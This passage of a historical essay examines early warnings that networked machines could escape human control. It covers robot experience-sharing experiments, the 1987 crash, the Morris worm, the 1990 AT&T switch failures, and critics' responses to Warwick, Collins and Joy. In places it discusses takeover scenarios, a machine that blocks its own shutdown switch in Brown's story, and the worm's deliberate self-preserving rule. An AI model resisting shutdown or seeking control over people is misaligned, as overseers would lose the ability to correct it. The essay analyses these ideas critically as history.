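2. It has two motors, each of which can run forwards, run backwards or stop, so it can take nine different actions. For each circumstance, it stores the chance of choosing each action.
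3. It picks an action at random according to those chances, as if spinning a roulette wheel with wider slots for the likelier actions.
4. It performs the action briefly and scores the result. With nothing in range, going forward is good. With an object fairly near, getting further away from it is good.
5. It raises the chance of repeating an action that succeeded and lowers the chance of repeating one that failed.

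Everything the robot learns is therefore in 5 × 9 = 45 numbers.

Suppose a robot that has learned nothing has an obstacle near its left side. It has nine possible actions, each with a chance of 11.1 per cent. It happens to run its left motor forwards and stop its right one, which turns it right, away from the obstacle, and this counts as a success. If a success moves an action's chance a fifth of the way to 100 per cent (the fraction is invented), the chance of this turn rises from 11.1 to 28.9 per cent, and the other eight actions drop to 8.9 per cent each to keep the total at 100. If the robot next drives straight ahead and gets closer to the obstacle, it cuts the chance of driving ahead by a fifth, from 8.9 to 7.1 per cent, and shares the difference among the other actions.

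The robot learns much more from a success than from a failure, because a failure rules out only one of nine actions and doesn't show which of the others is right. This may explain the finding in Kelly's doctoral thesis, *The Development of Shared Experience Learning in a Group of Mobile Robots*, that rewards alone worked much better than punishments alone, and that a combination worked best.

Kelly and Keating pointed out that their scoring rules were too general to specify which actions a robot should take, but the robot could not change the rules.

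### Sharing experience

After each trial, a robot could send the others a message giving the circumstance it was in, the action it tried and the score it received. A robot that received the message updated its own chances as if it had tried the action itself. In the example above, a second robot that had never been near a wall would also raise its chance of turning right from 11.1 to 28.9 per cent.

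In the 1996 experiment, two robots learned at the same time by the same method, but only one received the other's experiences, so the researchers could compare it with the robot that only sent them. The receiver learned faster and more robustly. It could also change its chances in bigger steps, which a robot learning alone could not do because of noise (errors such as false echoes). With big steps, one false echo can undo a good deal of learning, but a robot that gets twice as many trials gets the evidence to correct the error sooner. Kelly, Keating and Warwick (1997), in *Mutual learning by autonomous mobile robots*, again found that the receiving robot learned faster and more robustly.

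The next experiments let every robot both send and receive. *Faster learning of control parameters through sharing experiences of autonomous mobile robots* (Kelly and Keating, 1998) reported that two robots sharing in both directions learned faster and more repeatably than robots learning individually. *Increasing Mobile Robot Learning Rates Through Sharing of Experiences* (Keating and Kelly, 1998) reported faster and more robust learning in groups of two and four. *Increased learning rates through the sharing of experiences* (Kelly and Keating, 1998) reported that learning improved with more robots.

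These results are believable and not very surprising. If four robots each make ten trials a minute and share the results, each has forty trials a minute to learn from. People can't share practice this way. Someone who has been told how to ride a bicycle still has to practice. To that extent, the experiments support the writers who thought that links give machines an advantage over people.

The same method would also spread mistakes. If one robot had a faulty sensor and scored a collision as a success, every robot that received the message would become more likely to collide. The receivers did not test a report before accepting it, although their own later trials would tend to correct any error.

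Sharing worked because all the robots had the same sensors, motors, and lists of circumstances and actions, which their designers had chosen. In *Dynamic automata for mobile robot learning*, Ashdown and Mitchell (2005) acknowledged that critics had called the fixed set of circumstances arbitrary, and proposed a set that could change.

People had decided what every message between the robots in these papers meant, so an engineer with the two fixed lists could have read them all. If a score is simply success or failure, there were only 5 × 9 × 2 = 90 possible messages. The robots were therefore not inventing a language, although the publisher of Warwick's *March of the Machines* promised readers robots that "communicate in their own language".

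Another experiment in Kelly's thesis, on flocking, bears more closely on the question of goals. The robots located one another by infrared, each using a separate frequency so that their signals did not collide. This communication did not give them a purpose, and without a leader or a destination they gathered in a clump, "since they have no motive to go anywhere". They flocked properly only when Kelly introduced a leader, a role that could pass from one robot to another.

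### From Reading to Buffalo

The most famous experiment with the Dwarfs took place on 15 November 1996. One robot, Bashful, was at Reading, and another, Happy, was at the University at Buffalo in New York State. Each robot exchanged radio signals with a personal computer in its laboratory, and the two computers communicated over the internet. *Robot Teachers*, Goldbaum's article in the University at Buffalo's newspaper, gives the fullest account.

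The robot Happy stood still at first while it received information from another robot, Bashful. Moments later it began to move erratically, and soon it was gliding around a pen with cardboard walls. It then started bumping into the walls, perhaps because the floor was slippery or its wheels were dusty, but it soon slowed down, which the researchers took as a sign that it was adapting. The robots also swapped roles, so each learned from the other, but each lost what it had learned when it was switched off.

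Other reports differ. Salon described only Bashful's lesson to Happy and placed it in 1998. Down To Earth's *Robohelp* first states that the robots taught each other, but then describes teaching in only one direction. Goldbaum's account of the exchange deserves more weight because she worked for the university where half of the experiment took place. She gives the day only as Friday. The date comes from *Re: the robot scenario* (Blanco-Losada, 1996), a mailing list post that copied a Reuters report the following day. The University at Buffalo's online archive dates *Classroom Spans The Globe As Robots Learn A Lesson Via The Internet* (1996) to 19 September, which is probably a mistake because Reuters reported the event in November.

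Reuters reported that one robot had programmed another "without human intervention". Warwick called this a world first and added that computers might have apocalyptic consequences for mankind after another 15 to 20 years. Reuters' description is fair in one sense, because nobody steered the robots or typed in the lesson once they were on.

But people had intervened a great deal beforehand. They built both robots, carried one across the Atlantic, connected the computers and wrote the programs. Iain Goodhew, a doctoral student from Reading, told Goldbaum that he and his colleagues had given the robots two rules, that it is good to go forward and good to move away from objects. These rules match those in the published papers. If the rest of the method did too, Bashful's messages could change at most 45 numbers in Happy's memory. They could not change how Happy scored its actions, add a new kind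 of action or alter the program that read the messages. Bashful programmed Happy only in the sense that it supplied some values for a program people had written.

Mohammed Safiuddin, the Buffalo professor who took part, said the demonstration required no extraordinary hardware or software. He hoped it would lead to machines that could correct their own faults with instructions from the internet. That hope was sensible, but a factory machine that accepts corrections over the internet can also accept bad ones, which can reach a thousand machines as easily as one.

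The experiment showed that one machine could pass learned behaviour to another quickly and over a great distance. Everything about the interaction was foreseen, except perhaps the dust, and neither robot acquired a goal of its own.

### The crash of October 1987

In Prospect, Collins gave the Wall Street crash of 1987 as his example of unpredictable network behaviour, calling it "a real life computer-generated crisis". In his account, selling by computers fed a panic, and only the decision to shut down the markets prevented further damage.

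The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, tested ideas like these against records of individual trades. On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading American shares, fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. Its largest one-day fall in the crash of 1929 was 12.8 per cent.

Ordinary financial and political news started the decline, not computers. On the previous Wednesday, the government had announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than the markets expected, and members of Congress had proposed ending tax advantages for company takeovers. Both gave investors reason to think shares were worth less. The Task Force wanted to know why the fall became so steep.

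Much of its answer concerned portfolio insurance, a strategy that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses. A computer model calculated how much of a fund to keep in shares at each level of prices, which meant selling as prices fell and buying as they rose. Most portfolio insurers sold index futures in Chicago rather than the shares themselves. These futures are contracts whose value follows the general level of share prices. The selling spread to New York because it made futures unusually cheap compared with shares, so other traders bought futures and sold the corresponding shares in New York, often through the exchange's automated order system.

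Each fund's program could work exactly as its designers intended and still contribute to a crash. Suppose bad news lowers prices by 4 per cent, and for every 1 per cent fall, the insurers sell enough to lower prices by a further *k* per cent. The total fall is 4 + 4*k* + 4*k*² and so on, which comes to 4/(1 − *k*) if *k* is less than 1:

- With one small insured fund, *k* is close to zero and the fall remains about 4 per cent.
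- If *k* is 0.5, the fall is 8 per cent.
- If *k* is 0.8, the fall is 20 per cent.
- If *k* is 1 or more, prices keep falling until somebody stops selling or starts buying.

A manager who tested the strategy on one fund would find nothing wrong with it, because *k* depends on how many other funds use it. The Task Force made a similar point when it wrote that investors had relied on an "illusion of liquidity". They assumed there would always be enough buyers, which was true only when a few investors sold and not when everybody sold at once.

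Collins's main point has good support. In *The Crash of 1987* (2017), Bookstaber, who had been at the centre of the events, also blamed a programmed strategy that reinforced its own effects. He thought the crash was worse because the share market in New York was slower than the futures market in Chicago. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, called this kind of explanation perhaps the most widely held.

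But Collins was wrong that nobody had predicted the result. In 1983 Bruce Jacobs of the insurance company Prudential had warned that price movements would tend to snowball if many investors used portfolio insurance. "Computer-generated" also overstates the machines' role. Traders who tried to profit from the fall, some of them by selling before the insurers could, sold about $1.75 billion of shares in New York that Monday, almost exactly as much as the portfolio insurers sold there. A few mutual funds sold another $900 million, partly because their customers wanted their money back. GAO's *Financial Markets* (1988), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, blamed a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors.

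People made the final decisions about what the portfolio insurers sold. The Task Force estimated that following the models would have meant selling between $20 billion and $30 billion over a few days. On the Monday, portfolio insurers sold shares and futures worth nearly $6 billion, which the Task Force called a small fraction of the amount the formulas indicated. The market could hardly have absorbed much more, but people were also choosing how much to sell. One large investor, for example, began selling shares directly at about half past ten, sold 13 batches of nearly $100 million each, and stopped at about two o'clock.

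Collins's claim that shutting the markets prevented further damage is weaker, because the New York Stock Exchange stayed open on both days and stopped trading only in some individual shares. The important closure was on the Tuesday, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in index futures for about 45 minutes.

| Tuesday 20 October | What happened | The Dow |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Buyers returned after the Federal Reserve promised support | Rose nearly 200 points |
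| Mid-morning to midday | Insurers and others sold heavily | Fell to just above 1,700 |
| 12:15 to just after 1:00 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading | Rose 125 points |
| The next half-hour | Futures trading and the insurers' selling resumed | Fell almost 100 points |
| 2:00 to 3:30 | Large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares | Rose 170 points |

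The closure helped, but most of the gain disappeared when it ended. The Task Force thought the companies' decision to buy turned the market. The Federal Reserve's support, which *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) examines, also gave investors confidence. So Collins was right that people ended the crash, but they did so mainly by buying shares and lending money.

The prospect of a shutdown may even have made the fall worse. In the middle of Monday the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950, and the last 100 points came after reports that the New York exchange might close. Investors who fear they won't be able to sell in an hour have a reason to sell now. An emergency switch can therefore cause trouble before anyone uses it, at least if people can guess when someone is about to.

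The crash also doesn't fit well with the idea that linked computers become a single organism. The Task Force traced many of the problems to "the failure of these market segments to act as one". On Monday afternoon, delays in the automated order system discouraged the traders who bought futures and sold shares. The two markets then became disconnected, and both went nearly into free fall. The links between them had spread the selling, but prices became even more disorderly when those links failed.

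Of the three things a case might show, the crash gives the strongest evidence of an interaction that most people involved did not foresee. Selling spread quickly, but the decline took several trading days, and thousands of people watched it happen. The programs sold shares because their owners wanted to limit losses, and no computer had a goal of its own.

### A worm that copied itself too often

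Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anybody's help. Morris's worm got into computers by guessing passwords and through faults in two common programs, one for email and one for looking up users. Some computers were also set up to let users of certain other machines log in without a password, and the worm could use this to spread.

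Morris meant the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. A new copy was supposed to check whether another copy was already running on the computer, and if so, one of the two would normally stop. But a programmer could have kept the worm out by making a computer falsely report that it already had a copy. To prevent this, Morris had the worm ignore the answer one time in seven.

That was far too often. If copies on other machines try to enter a computer 70 times in an hour, about ten stay. Each of the ten then tries to enter other computers, so attempts increase everywhere. Infected machines became so busy running copies of the worm that they slowed down or stopped working, and their owners noticed.

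The usual estimate, little more than a guess, is that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of those on the internet. It ran only on two makes of computer with a particular family of operating systems, so other machines were not infected, whatever they were connected to.

Restarting a computer removed the worm, which ran only in memory, but another copy could arrive minutes later, so people also had to close the faults it used. Programmers at Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Purdue and elsewhere analyzed the worm, and within about twelve hours the group at Berkeley had worked out ways to slow its spread. Most of the affected computers were back to normal within a few days.

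Many institutions had meanwhile disconnected from the network, the remedy Cahn would propose six years later. This kept the worm out, but it also kept out the instructions for removing it, which people were sending over the same network. Some had to use the telephone instead. Morris, who wrote the worm, had no way to call it back. A friend of his at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late to be much help.

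Epstein would probably have called the worm incredibly stupid, as he did viruses, and it couldn't change itself, the ability that made his imagined program hard to remove. But it spread without human help, disguised itself as an ordinary program, and was harder to keep out because of its one-in-seven rule, all features that the warnings associate with much cleverer machines. The rule was a simple kind of self-preservation that Morris included on purpose. It also led people to notice the worm, since a more cautious program might have gone undetected for much longer.

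The worm is strong evidence that a program can spread quickly. Its author did not foresee the interaction that caused the overload, but he did intend the worm to spread.

### Switches that reset one another

AT&T's telephone network, which failed on 15 January 1990, would have been a better example for Collins than the stock market. The company carried most of America's long-distance calls through 114 large computerised switches. A switch with a problem could stop taking calls, reset itself in a few seconds and return to work. Neighbouring switches needed this information so that they could route calls around it and later start using it again.

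At about 2:25 in the afternoon, a switch in New York reset itself after a minor fault. The reset should have had no further consequences, but a month earlier AT&T had installed new software in all its switches, and a programmer had misplaced one instruction in it. The mistake mattered only if two messages from a recovering switch reached a neighbouring switch within about a hundredth of a second of each other. The second message then damaged data the neighbour was using to process the first, and the neighbour reset to protect itself.

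A few seconds later the neighbour recovered, and its own messages could make other switches reset, including the one in New York. Switches across the network kept resetting for nine hours. Roughly half the calls people tried to make over AT&T's network failed, tens of millions in all.

The engineers could not end this by repairing the first switch, because it was already working again. They regained control by reducing the number of messages between the switches. To see why that works, suppose, with invented numbers, that a recovering switch sends each of its five neighbours 100 messages a second at random moments. The chance that a neighbour gets a second message within a hundredth of a second of the first, and so resets, is about 63 per cent. Each recovery then causes about three more resets, and the failure spreads. At 10 messages a second the chance is under 10 per cent, so each recovery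 causes about half a reset and the failure dies out. AT&T later went back to the older software while it corrected the mistake.

In this case, the switches disabled one another with messages meant to help them recover. The failure involved no intelligence, nobody had attacked the network, and there was no investor panic to complicate the explanation. The switches all ran the same program, so they shared any weakness in it. The network had spare routes in case a switch broke down, but these were little help when the switches at both ends kept resetting.

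Even this failure could partly have been predicted from the parts. The misplaced instruction was in every switch's program, and a careful reader could have found it without studying the network. But that reader might well have missed how much harm it could do. The fault would have put an isolated switch out of action for a few seconds, but it stopped half the calls on the network because each switch passed it on.

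The AT&T failure is clear evidence that faults could spread quickly and that machines could interact in unforeseen ways, but it provides no evidence that they had independent goals. Each switch was attempting the recovery AT&T had designed, which was to return to service and notify neighbouring switches.

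## How did reviewers, scientists and the press respond?

The surviving record of responses is very uneven. Kevin Warwick attracted reviews, interviews, jokes and a website devoted to mocking him, whereas no published reply to Tebbutt's 1983 column is known. The lack of replies doesn't mean that Tebbutt's readers rejected his warning, because MicroScope was a trade paper that people read at work and threw away, and readers who agreed with the column had as little reason to write in as those who thought it was nonsense.

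A week after Collins's article appeared, The Spectator printed two responses, a joke from Partridge about vacuum cleaners and a letter from Cahn about the off switch. Two American trade magazines reviewed Collins's novel *Computer One* in 1997, four years after it came out in Britain.

The reviewer for Publishers Weekly thought the premise was old and named a Fredric Brown short story that had already used it. The resemblance is closer than the review suggests, because Brown's story has both the linked computers and the useless switch. It is about a page long and dates from 1954, nearly forty years before Collins. In it, an engineer joins the computers of every inhabited planet into one machine, and a colleague asks it whether there is a God. It answers that there is now, and a bolt of lightning fuses the switch shut before the engineer can turn the machine off.

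Publishers Weekly also complained that Collins gave readers explanation in place of setting and character. Kirkus Reviews called the story chilling but "talky", and disliked its "pontificating". Neither reviewer asked whether Professor Yakuda's theory was true, which reviewers of fiction have no duty to do. But the speeches they disliked contained Collins's argument. Because he presented his theory in a novel, they treated it as a fault in the storytelling, and few of the scientists who could have tested it were likely to review a thriller.

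### The reviews of *March of the Machines*

Warwick's book came out in March 1997. Its reviewers tested its argument, but they also criticised Warwick himself. The two kinds of criticism need separating, because criticism of Warwick doesn't show that his argument is wrong.

John Durant, a specialist in the public understanding of science, reviewed the book for the New Statesman in April. He picked out a passage about the 1996 chess match in which Garry Kasparov lost the first game to IBM's computer Deep Blue but won the match. Warwick wrote that Deep Blue had "let Kasparov win", having already shown him who was the better player. Durant said the book contained rather a lot of this, and he couldn't tell how seriously Warwick meant it.

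One objection to the argument is that Warwick assumes in the passage that machines have motives, which is what he needed to show. Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through possible positions and scoring them, and had no other aim, such as sparing an opponent's feelings, that could have led it to lose on purpose.

Durant's uncertainty about the tone was reasonable too. In his article for Times Higher Education, Warwick concluded that if a person with a thousand times normal brain power became a danger, people could give them "the concrete wellington treatment" and drop them in the Thames. A few paragraphs later he told readers to prepare for slavery and human farms. He probably meant the second passage more seriously, but he wrote both in the same cheerful voice.

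Durant also argued that computers were "not threats to us, but rather expressions of our power", because people use machines, not the other way round. This was true of the computers of 1997, but it is a weaker reply to Tebbutt or Winner, who thought people could lose control of machines they were still using.

Finally, Durant wondered why Warwick went on working in cybernetics if he believed his own thesis. Warwick's decision to continue is weak evidence that he didn't believe it, and has no bearing on whether it was true. If a hundred laboratories are trying to build intelligent machines, closing one delays the result very little, and a worried professor might prefer to stay and work on a defence. Warwick said he was doing this, telling Salon in 1999 that people had to connect machine intelligence to the human brain and that it was "a race against time".

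Don Braben, who had run a research-funding scheme at the oil company BP, reviewed the book for New Scientist on 10 May. He began by saying that specialists love to share dire predictions, which come from their limited perspectives. A limited perspective doesn't make a forecast false, but it is a good reason for caution, since Warwick's forecast depended on how governments, armies and companies would behave, and he was not a specialist in any of them. Braben's more damaging criticism was that intelligence was central to the thesis but Warwick had failed to define it clearly.

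The next day Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a rematch. The result supported Warwick's claim that machines were overtaking people at particular skills, but it didn't resolve Braben's difficulty, because it didn't show how winning at chess was connected to ruling the world.

Andrew was more favourable when he reviewed the revised edition in Kybernetes, a journal of cybernetics. He was generally sympathetic to Warwick's approach and expected that most people in artificial intelligence and computing would be too. This was only his guess about his colleagues, but it is some evidence that specialists did not simply ridicule the book. He enjoyed its chatty style but thought Warwick several times promised a profound revelation and then disappointed the reader.

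Andrew also noticed an inconsistency. Warwick accepted that machines would have different emotions from people, yet he listed music among the fields in which they might be creative. Andrew argued that if people are to judge the music, they must always have the advantage. "Always" is too strong, because a machine could learn from examples what pleases people without being pleased itself. But the inconsistency is real, and it also affects Warwick's suggestion that machines might hunt people for sport and stage gladiatorial combats. Those are human entertainments, and a machine with very different emotions has no obvious use for them.

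Andrew thought Warwick was "jumping the gun" in expecting machines to organise a deliberate takeover soon, but that his message deserved careful attention. He thought machines might seriously harm people without any takeover, for instance when a technology's short-term benefits tempt people to play down its bad side effects. He gave the motor car as an example.

Opinion among scientists at large is harder to establish. Nelson wrote in January 1997 that most of them predicted "mutual and helpful" co-existence with robots, but this may have been only a journalist's impression. Some enthusiasts didn't read Warwick as a pessimist. In October 1999 members of an email list for Extropians, who hoped to use technology to surpass human limits, discussed Salon's interview with him. Grigg's message *Professor Cyborg.. and the Matrix dilemma rebutted by Donaldson* (1999) includes a remark by Eliezer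 Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning about superhuman AI. He said he would not fear the outcome if all of humanity could face creating such an intelligence with "Warwick's sense of enthusiasm".

Another member of the list had bought Warwick's book from Amazon's British site because he believed nobody was distributing it in the United States. If he was right, this may partly explain why most of the reviews came from Britain. The University of Illinois Press issued the book as an American paperback in 2004, advertising it as "dystopian warnings" from a leading expert on robotics.

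### Professor Cyborg

Newspapers had been interested in Warwick since at least September 1995, when Connor covered his British Association talk in The Independent. Connor called him one of Britain's leading experts in cybernetics, mentioned the Terminator, Arnold Schwarzenegger's killer robot, in the second sentence, and quoted no critic. Yet Warwick's claims were fairly cautious. He said that machines might surpass people, that it would be crazy to say they couldn't, and that no scientific theory ruled it out. Few scientists would have disputed this. He also said there would be enormous benefits in the short term.

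In 1995 Warwick expected a computer to match some human thinking abilities within fifty years. Eighteen months later, the publisher's description of his hardback made the bolder claim that his robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years. A description of the revised edition left out the ten years and said only that robots might soon be more intelligent than people "in some ways". In 1999 Warwick told Salon that computers would have roughly the power of human brains in twenty to thirty years.

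Taken at face value, these forecasts moved the date from 2045 to 2007 and then to between 2019 and 2029 within about four years, though the small robots at Reading had not changed nearly enough to explain the shifts. The forecasts don't describe exactly the same thing, however, and Warwick may not have written the publisher's descriptions.

In August 1998 a surgeon put a small glass capsule containing electronics under the skin of Warwick's arm. When Warwick entered his building at Reading, doorway sensors detected the capsule, and doors opened, lights came on and his office greeted him by name. He had the capsule removed after nine days. Salon collected some of the British reaction. The Guardian called the experiment "a stunt in cybernetics", and the Glasgow Herald described Warwick as a "publicity-hungry scientist" with party tricks. Other observers thought the work frivolous compared with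 medical research on implants.

Newspapers called Kevin Warwick "Professor Cyborg", after the science-fiction term for a being that is part human and part machine. He planned a second implant that would connect his nervous system to a computer, and later to his wife's nervous system. Tabloids called it the "love chip". Warwick replied "Mhm" when Abram (2019), in the interview *Professor Kevin Warwick*, told him that he had earned the nickname "Captain Cyborg".

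Kevin Warwick's 2002 autobiography, *I, Cyborg*, drew more criticism. A *Short Cuts* column in the London Review of Books noted that the book catalogued his press and television appearances in great detail, while also acknowledging that he had been criticised for seeking them. The column recommended Kevin Warwick Watch, a website that mocked him and counted such things as his references to Mrs Warwick. It also sensibly objected that the chip in his first implant would have worked just as well outside his body. A severely disabled person, who might really need doors to open automatically, could have one fitted to a wheelchair.

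That objection is to Warwick's remedy, the implants. He wanted implants because he thought people would have to acquire some of the abilities of machines to avoid being controlled by machines. Two or three sentences of the column are about that danger, and the rest is about the implants, the prose and the author.

Publicity spread Warwick's warning. His ideas and robots appeared on BBC television and radio, and in December 2000 he gave the Royal Institution's Christmas lectures, a series for children that Michael Faraday started in the 1820s. The invitation suggests that the institution took him seriously as a scientist.

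But it seems to have made specialists less willing to believe him. Sian Griffiths, who reviewed his book *QI* for Times Higher Education in 2000, wrote that his habit of hyping his claims had "done him no favours among more cautious academic colleagues". Her criticism is more credible because she was sympathetic to him. She had edited a book to which he contributed, and she ended her review by saying that universities would be more fun with more professors like him.

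Griffiths had also watched him win over an audience at the Edinburgh Book Festival that year. When the American feminist Andrea Dworkin aimed a remark about mad scientists at him, he calmly described his next implant. He added that researchers in Atlanta had put a similar device into the brain of a stroke patient, who could now move a cursor by thinking. Griffiths noted that he had found it harder to persuade people that computers would soon take over. That was a forecast, and he had no comparable example to support it.

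Others thought the damage extended beyond Warwick's own reputation. Writing for Vice in 2014, Martin Robbins quoted Warwick's predictions among the extravagant claims that he believed had been harming the reputation of robotics for decades. Without the publicity, Warwick might have kept his colleagues' respect but reached almost nobody else.

### A treaty against intelligent machines

Warwick saw an urgent need for an "anti-proliferation treaty", according to the publisher's descriptions of both editions. No government is known to have responded.

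The phrase recalls the 1968 nuclear treaty, which inspectors can enforce partly by measuring uranium and plutonium. A treaty on intelligent machines would need something to measure too, and Warwick conceded in *QI* that there was no accepted measure of intelligence. Governments could have limited computing power instead. The United States restricted exports of fast computers in the 1990s, but it had to keep raising the limit because ordinary computers soon exceeded it.

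A more practical treaty would have restricted what machines are allowed to control. Warwick told Salon that it would be "crazy and stupid" to let machines influence the running of the world, and his example of a defence system that fires without human action is much easier to define than intelligence. Around fifty countries later met at the United Nations in Geneva to negotiate a treaty on weapons that make life-or-death decisions without human intervention, according to The Conversation's *Lethal autonomous weapons and World War III*. The talks covered only a small part of what Warwick feared, and there is no sign that anyone there was responding to his book.

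### Three hundred people in Indiana

The subject could draw a crowd without Warwick. On 6 March 1999 more than 300 people filled an auditorium at Indiana University for a symposium called "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", according to the Los Angeles Times. Rob Kling, who studied the social effects of computers, organised it in response to new books by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec and Neil Gershenfeld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kurzweil and Moravec predicted that machines would become vastly more intelligent than people within the next century, and mostly looked forward to it.

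Kling asked of such machines, "Do they grow, do they spring up or are they built by companies?" Companies wanted robotic arms for particular jobs, and he saw very little demand for a general-purpose superhuman mind. This is a strong objection to a forecast that only extends a graph of computing power, since somebody has to pay for each new machine. It is weaker against Collins and Vinge, who thought a mind might spring up from networks that companies had built for other reasons.

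Kling also complained that the books left out people's dependence on "dumb" systems, and gave the year 2000 date error as his example. On this point he was much closer to Tebbutt, whose argument didn't depend on highly intelligent computers, than to Kurzweil.

The newspaper's columnist, Gary Chapman, thought the books had no answer to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that computers follow instructions without understanding what anything means. Searle's argument might well rule out downloading a mind into a computer, which Kurzweil and Moravec hoped would be possible, but it doesn't show that machines are harmless. A program that sells shares or fires missiles can do damage without understanding what it is doing.

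Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted research into the mind to continue. But he said that knowing how to split atoms is no reason to build an arsenal that could destroy life. He compared the issues in the books to a hot stove, which people should know about so that they don't touch it.

### Bill Joy and the missing brakes

Bill Joy was harder to dismiss than Warwick. He had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix, a widely used operating system, and had helped design Sun's microprocessors. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) described this career at length and said he trusted it was clear that he was not a Luddite. His essay also appeared in Wired, a magazine that had celebrated digital technology for most of the 1990s.

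Joy dated his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski argued that people would gradually let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions brought better results, and that people would eventually depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Tebbutt and Warwick had said much the same.

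Joy began showing the passage to friends and watching their reactions when they learned that Kaczynski had written it. He didn't record what they concluded, but this was a way to separate the argument from its author, since learning who wrote a passage doesn't change how good its reasoning is. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but still thought the passage had some merit.

He also raised his worries with Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That may be true, but it is little comfort, because the passage described people getting used to changes one step at a time until they could no longer refuse.

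Joy's essay got the most respectful hearing of these warnings, but it only partly supports the writers who warned about networks. Joy had worked on computer networking for 25 years, and he wrote that a program replicating out of control on a network could "at worst" disable a machine or bring down the network. He was much more afraid of robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines, because these could copy themselves in the physical world. His "at worst" is too optimistic where a network controls something physical, such as drug doses in a hospital.

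A New Statesman writer discussing Joy's essay seemed to accept its main premise, three years after Durant had dismissed Warwick in the same magazine. The writer predicted that machines would be much better at thinking and that people would be good at "carrying pots of tea, or cans of oil".

John Seely Brown, who had directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, his co-author on a book about information and society, replied to Joy in detail. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accepted that Joy had raised important questions but objected that he focused too narrowly on technology and left out the society around it. Joy had written that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid thought he couldn't find the brakes because he was looking for them inside the technology.

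They began with a 1940 forecast by R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, who predicted that uranium would heat and light every home and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power the family car. He admitted that nobody had worked any of this out yet, but called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail". As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had about 100 by then. Cost, protest, regulation and rival fuels had limited construction.

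Their best example, a more recent one, was genetically modified crops, which both supporters and opponents thought were unstoppable in the late 1990s. Then European governments obstructed the crops, Indian farmers attacked companies selling the seeds, and shoppers refused the food. One firm earned less than a million dollars from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, and faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize got into the food supply.

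This shows that a society can stop a technology that looks inevitable. But shoppers could refuse modified maize because they could buy other maize, and people can't so easily refuse the network that runs the banks. The opponents also acted because somebody had alarmed them, which Brown and Duguid partly concede when they say that people who want to discuss an unfamiliar technology have to do a lot of shouting first. If warnings help a society slow a technology down, then Joy's essay was an attempt to do that, even if he thought society had no means of doing it.

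Brown and Duguid answered Joy's central fear, self-replication, by going back to Thomas Malthus, the economist who warned in 1798 that population would outrun food. A population that doubles every 25 years doubles eight times in two centuries and becomes 256 times as large, while food production that grows by its original amount every 25 years reaches only nine times its starting level. The world's population actually grew about sixfold and food production kept up, because farming improved and people in towns had smaller families. Brown and Duguid argued that anything that replicates needs suitable surroundings, and that people can change those surroundings.

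They applied this to computer networks. Users can defend themselves against a virus by disconnecting or shutting down, and the links that spread a virus also spread the cure. Both claims are true, but a user who disconnects can't get the cure over those links, as the institutions that disconnected during the Morris worm found.

Brown and Duguid doubted that robots would ever compete with people, because robots had no social life. They thought artificial life would remain a metaphor for society, and no threat to it, at least until machines could organise themselves well enough to reach an agreement or pass a law. They also cited a poll from Humanoids 2000, a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which experts rated from zero to five the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings". The collective answer was zero. These experts knew better than almost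 anyone how badly robots worked in 2000, which made their answer good evidence about the next ten years but much weaker evidence about the long term.

Their most practical criticism was that Joy's alarm could lead readers to despair, because his remedy depended on scientists refusing to do dangerous work and seemed weak compared with the extinction he described. Exaggeration could also do harm, as Malthus's forecast had when it helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

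### Attention without action

Joy got the respectful hearing that Warwick wanted, and Warwick got far more coverage than Collins. Comparing the writers helps in judging why the warnings had so little effect.

| Writer | Standing | Where the warning appeared | What he asked for | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tebbutt | Computer journalist | A trade paper | Nothing, since he had no solutions | None |
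| Collins | Biologist and novelist | A novel and magazines | A responsible discussion, and a switch | Dismissive letters; reviews of the novel as fiction |
| Warwick | Professor of cybernetics | Books, newspapers and broadcasts | A treaty, and implants | Wide coverage, mixed reviews and mockery |
| Joy | Chief scientist of a computer company | Wired | Scientists to refuse dangerous work | Wide debate and a detailed reply |

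Artificial intelligence had a poor record, which gave everyone a reason to doubt the warnings. The American military had funded the field lavishly in the 1980s, and by 1999 nearly all the companies that grew out of the research had disappeared, the Los Angeles Times reported. Kuipers thought this made the field look worse than it was, because other kinds of programming had absorbed its successes. But the record can't explain why Joy was better received than Warwick, since both wrote after the same failures. It also should have counted for little against Tebbutt, whose argument depended on useful and trusted computers that already existed.

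Science fiction helped people picture the idea but also made it easier to dismiss. Brady (2000), in *Slaves with sensors*, pointed out that "robot" had come to mean both a creature of fiction and the vastly different machine on a production line. Newspapers used the Terminator to explain Warwick's forecast, and even Griffiths, a friendly reviewer, said that, put baldly, it sounded like a "grotesque sci-fi fantasy". Joy asked himself why he hadn't worried earlier, when such disasters were so common in fiction. He decided that people get used to new things too readily and stop questioning them. His own essay was full of science fiction, including the Borg, the half-mechanical villains of *Star Trek*, but people still took it seriously.

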